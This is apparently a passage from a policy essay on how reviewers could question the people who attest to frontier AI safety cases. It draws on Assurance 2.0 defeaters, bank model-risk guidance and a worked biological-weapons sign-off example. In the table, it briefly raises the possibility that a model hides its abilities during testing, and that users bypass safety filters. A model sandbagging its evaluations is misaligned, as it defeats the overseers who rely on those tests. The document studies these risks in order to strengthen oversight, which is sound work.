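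The agencies also say a reviewer should examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense, whether its predictions came true, and whether it still works as conditions change. For an AI evaluation, a questioner could ask why the attester thinks the test measures the danger, whether its earlier results were right, and what would make the attester withdraw the conclusion. Checking predictions is much harder for AI. A bank learns within a few years how many borrowers defaulted, but a company that rates the risk of catastrophe as very low learns almost nothing from a year without one. The company could instead ask attesters to predict results they will soon see, such as the next model's score on a test, and count their errors.

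An AI company that adopted this standard would go beyond what regulators ask even of banks. The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are new and changing fast. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including these types. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They give no figures on how often effective challenge catches a faulty model.

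### The search for defeaters

Safety engineers have worked out in more detail what to ask. They use the term "defeater" for a reason an argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test in which the model did help an attacker. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as mistakes by the graders. An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. For example, a model may really have failed a textbook exam but still be able to rescue a failed experiment.

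Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters, or doubts about the case, part of *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their method for writing and checking safety cases. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains the procedure. A developer or reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The doubted claim and every claim that rests on it, up to the conclusion, then count as unsupported, and somebody has to investigate. If the doubt proves right, the developers must change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as too small to matter. If it proves wrong, the argument stands, and the developers can keep the doubt and its answer on file for later reviewers.

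They illustrate this with an electric light. The developers argue that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A reviewer objects that all three may be in order today and fail soon after. Every fact in the argument is correct, but the conclusion also needs a claim about the future. A sign-off on an AI model as of 15 July has the same weakness if the company changes the model in August.

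Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, want reviewers to keep looking for doubts until they are confident that none remain that could change the decision. An AI company would probably run out of time first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to frontier AI and proposed a way to rank defeaters (reasons to doubt the case), so developers can investigate the most important ones first. A questioner with only an hour could use the same ranking.

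Safety engineers disagree about whether a reviewer should see the doubts that developers have already resolved. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Others want to know which objections the developers considered and how they resolved them. A record of the debate is more useful for questioning, because a reviewer who sees that the team dismissed a serious objection in one line knows what to ask about. But a company could fill the record with objections chosen because they are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that developers record why they raised and dismissed each doubt.

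### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to state that its new model gives no serious help with biological weapons. Nobody can defend that statement until somebody defines "serious help". Anthropic's policy has a usable definition. A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for these weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

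In this invented sign-off, the company states that its model does not reach that threshold with its safeguards on. The company splits the statement into six claims with one attester each, and a reviewer asks each attester one question.

| Claim and attester | Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the most likely kinds of help (biosecurity lead) | Which kinds of help did you leave out? | "Help that depends on images. We had no safe test ready, so the sign-off excludes image uploads." | "We used the industry-standard tests." |
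| The testers got close to the model's best performance (evaluations lead) | What happened when you gave the model more attempts? | "Ten times as many raised the score from 41 to 44 percent. A hundred times as many added less than a point." | "We followed our usual protocol." |
| Beginners do little better with the model than with a search engine (study lead) | How large a benefit could your study have missed? | "About 17 percentage points, so don't rest the conclusion on this study alone." | "The difference was not statistically significant." |
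| The filters screen all traffic (safeguards lead) | How do you know that nobody bypasses them? | "Last week we compared the filter logs with the billing records for every account, including contractors." | "They are on by default." |
| The model in the tests is the one going on sale (release engineer) | What has changed since the tests? | "We retrained it once, then repeated the two biology tests most likely to change." | "Nothing important." |
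| Together, these claims support the conclusion (head of safety) | Which claims could fail for the same reason? | "The tests and the beginners' study both assume that the model did not hide its ability. If it did, only the filters are left, and I would not sign." | "We have several layers of protection." |

The study lead's good answer comes from a short calculation. Suppose the company gave the model to 60 beginners and only a search engine to another 60, and that nine people in the first group and six in the second completed a harmless stand-in task. The success rates were 15 percent with the model and 10 percent without it, a difference of five percentage points. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to 17 points better, so the model might nearly triple a beginner's chance of success, from 10 to 27 percent. A study lead who says only that the difference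 was not statistically significant is telling the truth, but leaves out that a study this small can easily miss a large effect.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a poor answer would leave a doubt open, even though it does not show that the claim is false. The sign-off would then lack support until the company resolved the doubt or narrowed the statement. A good answer can also narrow a sign-off. After hearing the study lead, the head of safety would have to rely more on the other tests and the filters.

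The head of safety should also not sound more certain than the other answers justify. A cautious rule from Bloomfield and Rushby is that the doubt about a conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. If each of the six attesters is 97 percent confident, the overall doubt could be as high as 18 percent, and this limit holds whether or not the claims are independent. They put little weight on the absolute figures and use them to compare parts of an argument. A company might learn, for example, that half of its doubt comes from the beginners' study.

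### Objections about the people who answer

Nobody fully understands every part of a long risk report, so a rule that required signers to do so might leave a company with nobody who could honestly sign. Justice Kennedy made a similar point about drug laboratories. But a company can divide the sign-off, as in the example, so that attesters answer only for work they directed or examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this approach to outside audits, with specialists for each field and a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole. The lead's job is still hard, because a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe.

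Questioning may also favour the wrong people. A fluent attester can gloss over a gap in the evidence, while a shy expert who knows where the gap is may look evasive. Hostile questions can also damage a blameless expert's credibility, as in Saul Kassin's experiment. It would help if attesters answered in writing first, brought their notes, and worked through a test transcript they had not seen. A second reviewer could then judge the answers from the written record, without hearing how confident the attester sounded. These changes would help less with an expert who is fluent, well informed and wrong, as Gareth Jenkins may have been about Horizon.

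Naming an attester also makes it easier for an AI company to blame an evaluator for a release that the chief executive wanted. To prevent this, a company should have each person sign only for what they have the power to decide. The evaluator would sign for the test and could refuse to do so, and the chief executive would sign separately for the release. The record of the questioning would also protect an evaluator whose warning the company had ignored.

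Critics of SB 1047's perjury clause exaggerated the threat of prison, but fear of liability can still lead attesters to bring a lawyer to an interview and say as little as possible. Lawmakers could separate interviews meant to find errors from proceedings meant to punish them. American law does something like this for air accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. An AI law could similarly protect honest answers to an evaluator while still punishing deliberate lies, but people harmed by a bad sign-off might then lose useful evidence.

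### Secrets, experts and delay

AI companies worry that outside reviewers will leak their secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and feared that evaluators embedded in their companies might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial secrets.

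However, an interview usually exposes less than other kinds of access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats interviews as a way to learn whether safeguards work in practice, and distinguishes them from access to highly sensitive assets such as model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, meaning reviewers who see confidential material but stay out of decisions in which they could exploit it. A company could let a clean team question the attester freely and restrict only what the team publishes. Having an employee sit in would be worse, because a junior researcher is less likely to admit a problem in front of a colleague who may report it to management.

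Few people are qualified to ask the questions, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts take part if they disclosed their holdings. Anthropic is stricter about its external reviewers. Neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. In a small field, that probably excludes some of the best-qualified people.

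AI could help the available experts prepare. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested language models on the safety arguments for two systems and found that the models could suggest both known and new defeaters. A model could draft a hundred objections, and a specialist could pick the six most worrying. The specialist would still have to judge the answers, and should probably not rely on the company's own model to generate objections to itself.

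Companies in a race will object most to delay. METR's reviews took between three and eleven weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one about $1 million or more. But these audits include much more than interviews. In the worked example, three reviewers who each spent an hour with each of the six attesters would need 18 hours of expert time, plus perhaps several days of reading. The company could hold some of the interviews before the last tests finished.

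Bank regulators also let a bank with an urgent need use a model before anyone has finished checking it, but the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. An AI company could similarly limit a new model to a small group of customers until its attesters had answered questions about the sign-off. This exception would work only if the company did not call every release urgent.

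### Would better records or repeated tests do more?

American audit regulators would object that a spoken answer leaves the next reviewer nothing to check, which is why AS 1215 does not accept an auditor's word in place of a missing record. A company could meet this objection by transcribing the interview and attaching each answer, with its supporting document, to the claim it concerns. If no document supported an answer, the claim would remain in doubt. But a critic could then ask why the company needs the interview if everything important has to be in the file anyway.

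There is a good case for spending the effort on records and tests rather than on questioning attesters, because a repeated test does not depend on the attester's memory, honesty or charm. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors who give limited assurance take the company's statements largely at face value. To give moderate assurance, they must rely mainly on direct evidence and rerun a sample of the company's evaluations. They also interview more people, but interviews alone are not enough.

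Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how deeply each could see into the model under audit, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's internals was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the response to one query as the response to another. A regulator could therefore sometimes accept extra queries when a company refuses access to its model's internals. The study did not test interviews, and no comparable experiment seems to have let an auditor give up some queries in exchange for time questioning the developer, so the relative value of questioning is still a matter of judgement.

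Questioning the lead of the invented beginners' study can reveal that the study is too small, but only more data can fix that. Repeating it with another 60 people in each group would reduce the margin of error on the combined result from about 12 percentage points to about 8, and reducing it to 3 would take roughly 930 people in each group. More data would not help, however, if the stand-in task was a poor substitute for the real one, because a larger study would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The catch-all lowest option in Anthropic's staff survey was a fault of this kind, and running the survey again would not have exposed it.

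Bloomfield and Rushby give a mathematical reason not to rely on tests alone. If all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, the best estimate is that it has about a 50 percent chance of running that long again without failing. Engineers would have to test an aircraft system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show by testing alone that it fails critically no more than once in a billion hours. Regulators can certify aircraft because the engineers also have good reasons to expect very few faults, based on how they designed and checked the system. A reviewer can examine those reasons by questioning the engineers.

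Questioning someone who attests to an AI system's safety is less useful in this respect. Bloomfield and Rushby were writing mainly about conventional software, for which they think justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a frontier model. An aircraft engineer can often explain why the software will not do something dangerous, but an attester for an AI system may be able to explain only why the tests did not find dangerous behavior. If a reviewer presses for a deeper reason, the honest answer may be that nobody knows. A rule that treated this as a poor answer would encourage attesters to invent an explanation.
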